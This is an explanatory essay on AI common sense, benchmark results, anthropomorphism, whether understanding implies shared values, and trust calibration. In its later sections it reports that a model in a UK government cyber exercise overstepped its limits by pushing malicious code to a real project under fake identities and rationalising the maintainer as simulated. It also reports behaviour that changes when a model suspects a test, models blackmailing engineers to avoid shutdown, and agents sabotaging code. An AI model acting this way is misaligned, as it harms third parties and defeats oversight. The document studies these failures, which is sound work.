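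The 23 percent can be read more favorably. If the model had a 63 percent chance on every grid regardless of the puzzle, it would get all ten right about 1 percent of the time. It did so far more often, which suggests that it had grasped some of the rules. Mondorf and colleagues also examined the numbers the model computes while reading a puzzle. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recoloring objects, produced more similar numbers than puzzles that required different ones, even when the grids looked quite different. This is evidence that the model has formed an abstraction, but as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't yet show that the model uses the abstraction to find its answer.

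But a system can do well on these puzzles without understanding the world. The team also trained a tiny network from scratch on nothing but colored grids, so it had no information about the world outside them. With 24 examples of each rule instead of three, it solved all ten grids in 58 percent of the puzzles, more than any of the language models did.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

Everyday questions are closer to what people want from an assistant. In older tests of common sense, a model has to work out, for example, what a pronoun refers to or how a situation is likely to continue. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes one of these tests, *WinoGrande*, as requiring knowledge of events, goals and causes that the sentence leaves out. The best models now do about as well as people on most such tests, so researchers have looked for questions that are easy for people but still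 hard for machines.

In the best-known example, someone wants to get their car washed at a car wash 50 or 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes replies from Gemini and DeepSeek that recommend walking because the distance is so short.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) investigated why. Six of the seven models tested favored walking. Hiding the distance moved every model toward driving, while changing the purpose of the trip had smaller and less consistent effects. The researchers also varied the distance and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. The pattern was much the same for both destinations, with models favoring walking for short distances and driving for long ones, though the car wash shifted answers somewhat toward driving overall. The models therefore treated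 the need to bring the car as one factor to weigh against a short walk, whereas a person would see that it requires driving at any distance.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions of this type. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or phone the provider. GPT-4o got 40 percent right, GPT-5.4 got 71 percent and Claude Opus 4.6, with time to reason, got 80 percent. Reasoning added only about 3 points on average, and lowered scores on some kinds of question. Questions like the car wash one were among the hardest, and GPT-4o missed all of them.

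Tang says that any adult would find these questions trivial but didn't test this formally. Every model got the same three questions wrong every time, and without human answers it is hard to know whether the models failed or the questions were flawed. There are also only five questions of each kind. The rise of 31 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is large enough to be credible despite these problems.

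Nine people averaged 83.7 percent on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions about space, time and social situations. SimpleBench's own page lists OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, at 41.7 percent and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4 percent. In June 2026 the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko listed Claude Fable 5 at 81.9 percent, and by September Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6 percent, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). Nine people are too few to show that the model is better than the average person, but a test designed to show that models lack basic sense no longer separates them from people.

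### Looking for what nobody has told you

A written question contains most of the information needed to answer it, but in an office or a kitchen, someone has to notice what is missing and find it. *RoboQuest* (October 2026) tested whether leading models could do this by having them control agents that had to search, inspect and try things out in a physical setting. The models failed most of the tasks. They reliably carried out the physical actions when the researchers supplied the hidden information, so clumsiness wasn't the main problem. Sometimes they never looked in the right place, and sometimes they saw the evidence but acted against it, for instance by misreading a label. One agent tipped a mug to read the writing on it and spilled the balls inside onto the floor.

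This kind of failure matters a great deal when people delegate work to AI systems. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had the technical skill to delete it but may not have checked what the storage volume held.

Models also misjudge what people are thinking. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) compared users' thoughts during real conversations with what models inferred. When one user mentioned having no microwave, GPT-5.4 inferred dissatisfaction with the previous answer, though the user had appreciated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook another user's frustration for approval. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate failures, and a human stranger reading the same text might have guessed wrong too.

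AI systems' weakness in unfamiliar settings may be disappearing. ARC-AGI-3, released in early 2026, is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of them, but at the time every leading model scored below 1 percent. Later that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed. The remaining difficulty seems to be working out how a game functions, since a model plays efficiently once it has done that.

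### What the achievements of 2026 show

In the same year, AI systems settled conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. In November 2026, an AI proof resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. No one would have predicted these results from an account of the common sense that AI systems lack.

These results pass Pfungst's most important control, the one Hans failed, in which the questioner didn't know the answer. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the system could not have read the proof in a user's prompt or copied it from its training data. However it found the proof, it was doing mathematics, but the result doesn't show whether the same system would drive to the car wash.

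Models can also keep up long pieces of practical work. The evaluation organization METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and found that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. An agent can't do a day's programming without noticing and correcting many of its own mistakes. But the tasks mostly involve software, the 27-hour tasks have answers that can be checked, and a 50% success rate is dangerously low for an agent with access to a live database.

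Several claims that critics made between 2018 and 2022 no longer hold. Mitchell wrote in 2018 that decades of work had made little progress toward giving machines everyday knowledge, but language models now have a vast amount of it. In 2022 Brachman and Levesque saw no alternative to writing knowledge down in symbols, but language models learned what they know from text. AI systems took about five years to do well on the puzzles Chollet published in 2019.

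In 2018 Gary Marcus called it "overattribution" to credit a system with a concept because it gives the right answers. The puzzle studies partly support this, since models still find shortcuts and still break rules that they have stated correctly. But the typical cause of failure has changed. In 2018 a machine typically failed because it lacked a fact that any child knows. A current model will almost certainly answer correctly if asked whether a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. It fails because it doesn't use the fact when needed, or uses it most of the time but not always. Such errors are rarer, but they are also harder to find by asking questions.

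### The opposite mistake

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers have worried so much about overestimating AI systems that they neglect the opposite error. This error, anthropocentric bias, means denying an AI a real ability because it fails or succeeds in ways a human would not. They describe two forms of it.

"Auxiliary oversight" is the mistake of concluding that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else caused the failure. In one study, people did better than language models at handling sentences with clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on harder sentences.

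Too little time to compute can have the same effect. Millière and Rathkopf gave an experimental model a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars" because something was too big. After a few steps of internal processing, the model favored "jars" as the thing that was too big. With more steps, it switched to the glow sticks. A tester who had stopped it early would have recorded a failure of common sense. *PotARCin* used low reasoning settings, so its results are open to this objection.

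One of Mitchell's own examples is in dispute for the same reason. She and Martha Lewis tested models on letter puzzles, such as what happens to "pqrs" if "abc" becomes "abd". When they shuffled the alphabet, people could still solve the puzzles, but GPT models did much worse. Mitchell and Lewis concluded that the models were not reasoning by analogy in any general way. Other researchers replied that the models could do the analogies but were bad at counting positions, which a shuffled alphabet requires. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. Someone deciding whether to use a model for a job that involves counting doesn't need to settle the dispute, because the model will get it wrong either way. The answer does matter for predicting what would improve the model, since one that only needs a counting tool is much easier to fix.

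Their other form, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a system can't be truly competent if its method differs from ours. Suppose a model learns a general procedure for addition that differs from the one taught in school. It may add better than any person, and it would be odd to say that it can't really add. Millière and Rathkopf think the right question is whether the method is robust and works on new cases.

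By that standard, the ConceptARC researchers were right to mark down some of the models' rules. A rule that depends on the arbitrary number for a color doesn't generalize, and a person's rule would have the same fault. But some of the unintended rules may have been fully general and just different from the one the designers had in mind, and the team's categories don't separate these from the rules that fail to generalize.

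A faulty test can also make a model look incompetent. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reexamined physics benchmarks on which leading models seemed far behind experts. Much of the gap came from errors in the questions, the official answers and the grading. On one benchmark, the score rose from 61 to 87 percent after experts corrected them. The researchers concluded that current models solve well-defined physics problems almost perfectly.

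### Kasparov and the pawn

The chess champion Garry Kasparov made the anthropocentric mistake in a 1989 interview. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes his reply when asked whether a computer would ever be world champion: "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" Kasparov explained that a program could not surpass human intelligence, which for him included intuition and imagination.

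In February 1996 Garry Kasparov played a chess match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. In the first game the computer gave up a pawn for no immediate gain, which damaged Kasparov's pawn structure and opened up the board. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had believed that a computer could not see the long-term consequences of such a change. He lost that game but won the match, and decided that the machine's intelligence was inflexible and that he had a few more years before a computer could beat him in a match, but Deep Blue did so the next year.

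Kasparov was right that Deep Blue had no intuition. It judged positions fairly crudely and made up for this by searching ahead through an enormous number of possible moves. But he wrongly expected a player without intuition to play like a human without intuition, making all the logical moves and none of the inspired ones. Deep Blue searched for winning moves, and some of these were moves that a human finds by inspiration.

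The website calls this error "mechanomorphism" and regards it as another form of anthropomorphism, because both assume that a mind has to work like a human one to work at all. People who anthropomorphize conclude from a machine's success that it is like us, while people who make the mechanomorphic error conclude that it can't succeed because it isn't like us. Kasparov made both errors in one match when he called the pawn move human and then went back to treating the machine as limited.

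Chess is a closed world, and Deep Blue could not have learned anything about car washes from brute search. His story is a reason not to rule out an ability because of how a machine works, but it is not a reason to assume the machine has that ability.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, with narrow programs at the bottom, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so there is no single scale on which to rank a chess program, a dolphin and a lawyer.

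An intelligence is "familiar" if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is like ours, and "strange" if it isn't. A strange intelligence may combine superhuman insight with errors that hardly any person would make, even within one subject. AI is strange because its structure, training and surroundings differ so much from those of any animal. On this view, we should expect both brilliance and foolishness from the same system, and neither is evidence that the other isn't real.

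Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example comes from image recognition, where researchers can make a program mistake one object for another by altering a picture in ways no person would notice. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but a 2019 study found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

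They argue that one absurd failure is therefore no evidence that a system lacks broad ability, and that a superb result is no evidence that it has the other abilities a person who achieved it would have. This contradicts the Ability Model, the habit of inferring that a person who can do something hard can also do easier things.

The argument may go too far in one respect, because one ability can be evidence of another even if abilities don't line up perfectly on one scale. In *PotARCin*, models that passed one test of a rule were more likely to pass the others, and newer models have improved on mathematics, programming and trick questions at the same time. A strong result in one area should therefore raise expectations in others somewhat, though by less than it would for a person. The comparison with optical illusions is only partly reassuring, because people have long known about their own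 illusions and design roads and cockpits to allow for them, while nobody has a comparable list of errors for a model released last month.

An AI system's success at one task can be poor evidence that it should be given control of another. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a good reason to trust a system with mathematics but a poor reason to trust it with a hospital's admissions. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports that a group of researchers, writing in *Science* in August 2026, proposed judging an AI by whether its strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, rather than by how close it is to human level. By that standard, a model that gives an absurd answer about a car wash could still be used to check invoices if it checks them well.

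The tests for a role also have to include questions that seem too easy to ask. An employer would never ask an applicant for a driving job whether the car needs to come along, because every applicant knows. With a strange intelligence, such a question may uncover a problem, and testers have to ask it more than once and in different words. If a single mistake could do serious harm, the average score is the wrong figure to look at. Qwen3.5-27B got 63 percent of the grids right, but it got all ten grids right in fewer than one puzzle in four.

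## Would an AI that understands people also act on their values?

An AI system could pass every test for a role and still do harm in it. The tests measure what a system knows and can do, but a system may know that an action would hurt someone and disregard the harm. People tend to overlook this. Participants in Myers and Everett's studies expected a machine that became more intelligent to also care more about others. Some AI researchers have similarly hoped that a machine that understood people well enough would be safe, or that people could then make it safe.

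### Telling a machine to avoid harm

The first of these hopes comes down to a short argument:

1. A machine can't avoid harm unless it can recognize harm.
2. A machine with a good grasp of people and the everyday world can recognize harm.
3. People can tell such a machine to avoid harm.
4. The machine will then avoid it.

The crash in Tempe illustrates the first step. An order not to hurt pedestrians would not have helped, because Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Current language models largely meet the second step, at least in conversation, since they can explain what is wrong with deleting a firm's tax records. Anyone can type the instruction in the third step, and PocketOS's agent had instructions of that kind. The fourth step is doubtful, and the machines Marcus and Davis hope for would be safe only if they also acted on what they understood.

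Melanie Mitchell has suggested that real intelligence may be inseparable from values and common sense. Hasselberger's coffee mug example offers some support for this, because a creature that wanted nothing would have no way to pick out the one fact about the mug that matters when the wind blows. But the example shows only that an intelligent machine needs some goal, not that it needs human goals. Deep Blue, for example, found strong chess moves with no goal except winning.

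### A goal that leaves something out

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that understanding alone would not make a machine safe. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Russell thinks people can't state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a very capable machine pursuing an incorrect objective could do enormous damage.

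Russell relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Russell's example is a self-driving car that accepts any address as its destination. Making the car a better driver will not make it start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by people would have to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replied that the program might understand those problems perfectly well. If people left something they valued out of those goals, damage to it would not count against the program's plan.

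A simple formula separates the two issues. Suppose the office agent from the shared-drive example scores each possible deletion like this:

score = gigabytes freed − w × predicted harm

The number w is the weight the agent gives to harm. Deleting the folder with the tax records would free 40 gigabytes, and deleting some old videos would free 30. If the agent thinks both deletions are harmless, it deletes the tax records. If it learns what the folder contains, it might predict a harm of 1,000 for that deletion, and with w at 1 it would delete the videos instead. With w at 0 it still deletes the tax records, however well it understands them. Learning about offices improves the agent's prediction of harm, which is what Brooks was talking about, but doesn't change w, which is what Russell was talking about.

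*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay on an AI safety forum, shows how hard it is to add the missing values one at a time. It imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that grants wishes by making some futures more likely than others. To protect the user, the device has a regret button and strongly avoids any future in which someone presses it. But a falling beam can kill the user before they press the button, and this satisfies the rule. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so one might expect a machine that understood the user to do better.

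Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, denied that an AI that understands people would necessarily act on their values. A comment in the forum discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explains this view with an AI whose programmers gave it the goal of making humans happy. The AI decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. It listens to the protests and understands that the programmers now regret the goal, but it carries on because they never made it share their values.

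The obvious solution is to give the machine the goal of doing what its makers mean. The usual objection is that they have to build in a goal before the machine is intelligent enough to understand them, so they can't ask the finished machine how to do it. Once the machine understands them, it has no reason to adopt their goal if it already has a different one. The instruction "do what we mean" works only on a machine that already tries to follow the intention behind instructions.

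This reply is sound for the machine it describes, but the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. Mitchell's suggestion could be roughly right about machines that learn from people even if it is false as a general law.

### Understanding first, goals later

Language models weaken the point about timing. A model first learns to continue a vast amount of human writing, much of it about what people want, fear and regret. A company then trains it to behave as an assistant. By then the model has a good idea of what "harm" means, so nobody has to define the word in code. The trainers still have to make the model act on that idea, but it can already understand the goal they are trying to give it.

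Attempts to train an AI to act on people's values may not succeed completely, because training can reward only behavior that someone or something checks. It is fairly easy to check whether a model finished a task, but much harder to check whether it would have avoided harming a stranger nobody had mentioned while doing it.

Hector Levesque demands that the right principles guide a system, and that it not just recite them when asked. Researchers can test for this by putting a model in a situation, watching what it does, and separately asking it whether doing so would be wrong. A British government laboratory did this after an accident in 2026.

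### Claude Mythos 5 and a stranger's software

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In one exercise, a model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

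Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly put the intended route into the network off limits. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then decided that a computer in the exercise would download software from a public project, which belonged to real developers unconnected to the test. The model submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press for its approval. An outside developer warned the maintainers, who did not accept the code, but the model was still pressing them when it ran out of its computation budget. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

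Some of this behavior was due to the test, since the error in the instructions left almost no legitimate way to succeed. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have flagged the behavior at once. But a person who found an exercise impossible would normally tell the organizers, and few would deceive a stranger.

### What the model said and what it did

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation offline for AISI. A model can hold only a limited amount of text, so on a long job it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 clarifications indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real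 internet. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the outside world, or asked it direct questions.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behavior did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued preparing or carrying out an attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

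Sixteen statements about who would be hurt had no visible effect, while one prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. Someone who cared about the maintainer would have needed only those facts to refrain from the attack. On this evidence, the model responded much more to the rule than to information about the person it protected. The prohibition still failed in the other three runs, and with so few runs the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

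Other models had the same inconsistency. Six of the seven the researchers compared, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, had a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

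The comparison would be easier to interpret if it had included people. People also break principles they sincerely state, especially when deep in a task. But a human tester with 16 notes saying the target was an innocent stranger would find it very hard to continue without noticing the contradiction.

### Excuses for continuing

Mythos 5 often wrote, both in the original run and in the reconstructions, that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. If it had really believed this, it would have failed because it misunderstood the situation, and the findings would not be evidence that a machine can know what people want and not care, although they at first seem to confirm this.

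Järviniemi and colleagues therefore examined the reasons models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds that they judged clearly invalid. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was staged, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 percent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it really was 2026. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never send anyone to attack a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. But the exercise had not sent it to the project; the model had found it through its own search.

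All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If they were simple mistakes, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish for a conclusion shapes how someone weighs the evidence. They suspect training favored models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusions let them finish the task, but they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

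If they are right, Mythos 5 doesn't fit the story of the AI that understands the protests and ignores them, because a machine that gave no weight to harm would not need excuses. In the formula, w might be above zero while the pull of the task pushes the predicted harm toward zero. Understanding and caring would then be less independent than the formula implies, because a strong enough goal can distort what a machine concludes about the world, and greater intelligence might only improve its excuses.

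This interpretation relies on what the model wrote while working and when questioned, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions. The model also often gave no excuse for continuing the attack. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which it continued contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the rest, the model may have failed to use what it knew, as models do when they recommend walking to the car wash.

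Anthropic's own experiments support the idea that the knowledge often went unused. The company replayed the incident many times without real internet access, and Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started from early points. When Anthropic rewrote some of the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people, the rate fell to 13 percent. In replays that started midway through the attack or later, the model stopped by itself only 2 percent of the time, or 5 percent when the record was edited to show that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" is responsible.

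The drop from 83 to 13 percent suggests that recognizing harm can lead a model to avoid it. The thought of harm changed what Mythos 5 did, provided that it came before the attack had started. This timing also helps explain why AISI's 16 clarifications had so little effect, since they came when the model was about to submit the code. But Anthropic inserted the thought. The model knew enough to think of it on its own, yet in most replays from early points without the insertion, it went ahead with the attack.

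### Newer models and the fear of being tested

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI created 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models on them. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
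|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

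The last column helps predict what a model would do elsewhere. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack was easy. Opus 5.5 has the same score for a better stated reason. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it hit its text limit before most runs ended. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because in 89 percent of its runs it stated, correctly, that its tool responses were fabricated. Attacking the outsider still broke the rules of the exercise.

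By these figures, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are far safer than the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic's replays gave a similar result, with newer models beginning the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized that they were being tested.

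AISI has some grounds for this doubt. In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its values were being tested in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. Their restraint shows that they know what is expected of them and can do it, but it is weak evidence of how they would act when they don't suspect a test.

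The issue extends beyond cyberattacks. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published safety information on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal processing linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

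In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to act the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and calls it prudent to "behave as if the consequences may be real". Mythos 5 did nearly the opposite when it persuaded itself that a real maintainer was simulated. A model may be able to explain this principle perfectly in conversation, but Levesque would ask whether the principle affects its work at all.

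### How common is the gap?

The Mythos 5 case is unusually well documented, but it involved a hacking exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to other work. Incidents this serious also seem to be rare in Anthropic's own testing. In September 2026 Anthropic described four earlier incidents in which Claude believed it was in a simulation without internet access but was actually online. The company searched its records for more, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, and found nothing else as severe. Such a search may miss cases in which the model convinced itself that its actions were harmless. AISI notes that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident for that reason.

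Experiments in other settings have also found models acting against values that an assistant would normally profess. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2025 in which models from several companies, faced with fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four more kinds of failure in newer models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Researchers designed these case studies to bring out bad behavior, so they show that it can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

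Questionnaires can easily miss such behavior. Mythos 5 would presumably have done well on the questionnaire in *Knowing But Not Doing*, since it gave sensible answers even about the attack it was in the middle of. A user who asks an assistant about its values before giving it access to an email account therefore learns more about its knowledge of values than about what it will later do with the account.

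### When human concepts are a good guide

Järviniemi and colleagues took the term "motivated reasoning" from human psychology. What Anthropic calls "momentum" resembles the human reluctance to abandon a plan after putting a lot of work into it. If such terms help explain what a model does, some of what people project onto language models may be justified.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this might be so. Predicting how a text continues is easier if you know who is speaking. A nurse, a swindler and a bored teenager would finish the same sentence differently, so a model trained on human text learns to simulate many characters. The developer then trains the model to answer as a helpful assistant, which selects and refines one of these characters. On this account, users talk to the Assistant, which is something like a character in a story the model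 is writing.

If the Assistant is roughly a humanlike character, people can predict what it will do by asking what a person with its traits would do. Marks and colleagues recommend that developers reason about AI psychology in this anthropomorphic way, and that they add examples of admirable AI characters to the training text so that the model has better characters to draw on.

They cite several kinds of evidence, the first of which is behavior. Anthropic's shorter article, *The persona selection model*, mentions that Claude expresses joy after solving a tricky programming problem and distress when it is stuck. Claude once promised to bring employees their snacks in person, dressed in "a navy blue blazer and a red tie". Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and conversational, which explains some of this behavior, but probably no one trained it to claim that it owned a blazer, which is something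 an office worker in a story might well say.

On its own, this evidence is fairly weak. We can learn something from it about how the model talks, but little about how it will act. ELIZA sounded sympathetic without simulating anybody, and almost any system that imitates human writing will sometimes sound joyful.

A more demanding test is to see what else changes when training changes one behavior, which is called generalization. Suppose a company trained a model to cheat on programming exercises, and the model also became dishonest in conversations about cooking, even though that training had nothing to do with cooking. If the training had taught the model that its character was a cheat, dishonesty elsewhere would follow, because people who cheat at one thing often cheat at others. A theory that predicts such side effects is more useful than one that only explains friendly phrases.

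The last kind comes from interpretability research, which examines the numbers a model computes internally. Anthropic says recent work of this sort suggests that models represent their own behavior in humanlike terms. This would help answer the objection that only the wording is humanlike.

In the forum version of their post, Marks, Lindsey and Olah write that they are unsure how completely the account explains an assistant's behavior, and that researchers still need to study how this depends on a model's size and training. They describe the account as a useful mental model. A later forum post, *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, argues that safety methods that act on the character will therefore be only as effective as the character's control over what the model does.

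Mythos 5 is a hard case for the theory because it answered direct questions as a decent assistant would but didn't act like one. Its character may have been flawed, like that of a conscientious person who cuts corners under pressure. Or training on long tasks may have added habits that have little to do with any character. Both explanations are consistent with the theory, so the incident doesn't test it. But human psychology would help predict the model's behavior only if the first explanation were right.

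A humanlike character is also not necessarily a good one. Models learned about kindness, fraud and self-deception from the same writing. The persona account therefore supports describing a model with human concepts, but not assuming that it shares the user's values. Expecting motivated reasoning from a model is anthropomorphic but may be accurate. It is a much riskier form of anthropomorphism to expect loyalty from a model because it writes warmly.

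Reasoning from how a model was made differs from projection as long as people check their conclusions against its behavior. Someone testing an AI agent could ask where a hardworking but overcommitted employee would go wrong, then give the agent a task it can't finish honestly. That test would have caught Mythos 5. Human psychology would have been less help in predicting one of its excuses, that a colleague must be imaginary because the calendar showed 2026, since no employee would argue that.

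## What keeps trust in line with what an AI can do?

Giving an AI agent a task it can't finish without cheating is a useful test only if its owner adjusts their trust in the agent based on the result. Engineers faced the same problem of adjusting trust with autopilots and factory controls long before language models existed. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude differs from reliance, which is a behavior. A pilot may trust an autopilot but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

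### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They use "resolution" to describe how finely a person's trust distinguishes between good and bad performance. Suppose a model is right 99 percent of the time about arithmetic and 60 percent of the time about tax law. A user who expects it to be right 85 percent of the time about arithmetic and 80 percent about tax law has poor resolution, because a large difference in ability has produced only a small difference in trust. Trust is more specific when a user relies on the model for arithmetic without extending that trust to everything else it does.

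When trust is poorly calibrated, people rely on automation too much or too little, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call misuse and disuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

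False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose a program flags 99 percent of fraudulent payments and only 1 percent of honest ones, and that 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Out of 100,000 payments, it will flag 99 fraudulent ones and 999 honest ones, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. Staff who learn to ignore the alarms will be right about most of them, but they will also miss the 99 frauds. According to Parasuraman and Riley, designers often cause these false alarms by forgetting how rare the event is when they set the alarm's sensitivity.

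Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. Often the remaining job is to watch the machine, as it was for the operator in Uber's test car.

### Why people stop checking

People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI rarely makes errors, and then miss the few it does make. Parasuraman and Riley found that how well people monitor a machine also depends on how much other work they have and how noticeable the machine's signals are.

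A reviewer who reads 50 letters a day drafted by an AI that gets 1 in 500 wrong will come across an error, on average, once every ten working days. On the other nine days, careful reading turns up nothing, and skimming would have done just as well. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people check an AI's work when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. On that view, checking less is partly a reasonable response to a good record. It becomes dangerous when a single missed error can do serious harm, or when the system changes without the reviewer noticing.

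When an AI improves, its reviewers may check it less carefully, and this can cancel out much of the improvement. Suppose an AI gets 1 letter in 100 wrong and its reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, so 2 bad letters in 1,000 go out. A new version gets only 1 in 500 wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20 percent. Now 1.6 bad letters in 1,000 go out, a drop of only a fifth, even though the AI makes 80 percent fewer errors.

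### When the model knows more than it tells

An AI could help by telling people which answers to check. A language model produces some of the information needed to do this. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, but users normally see only the text.

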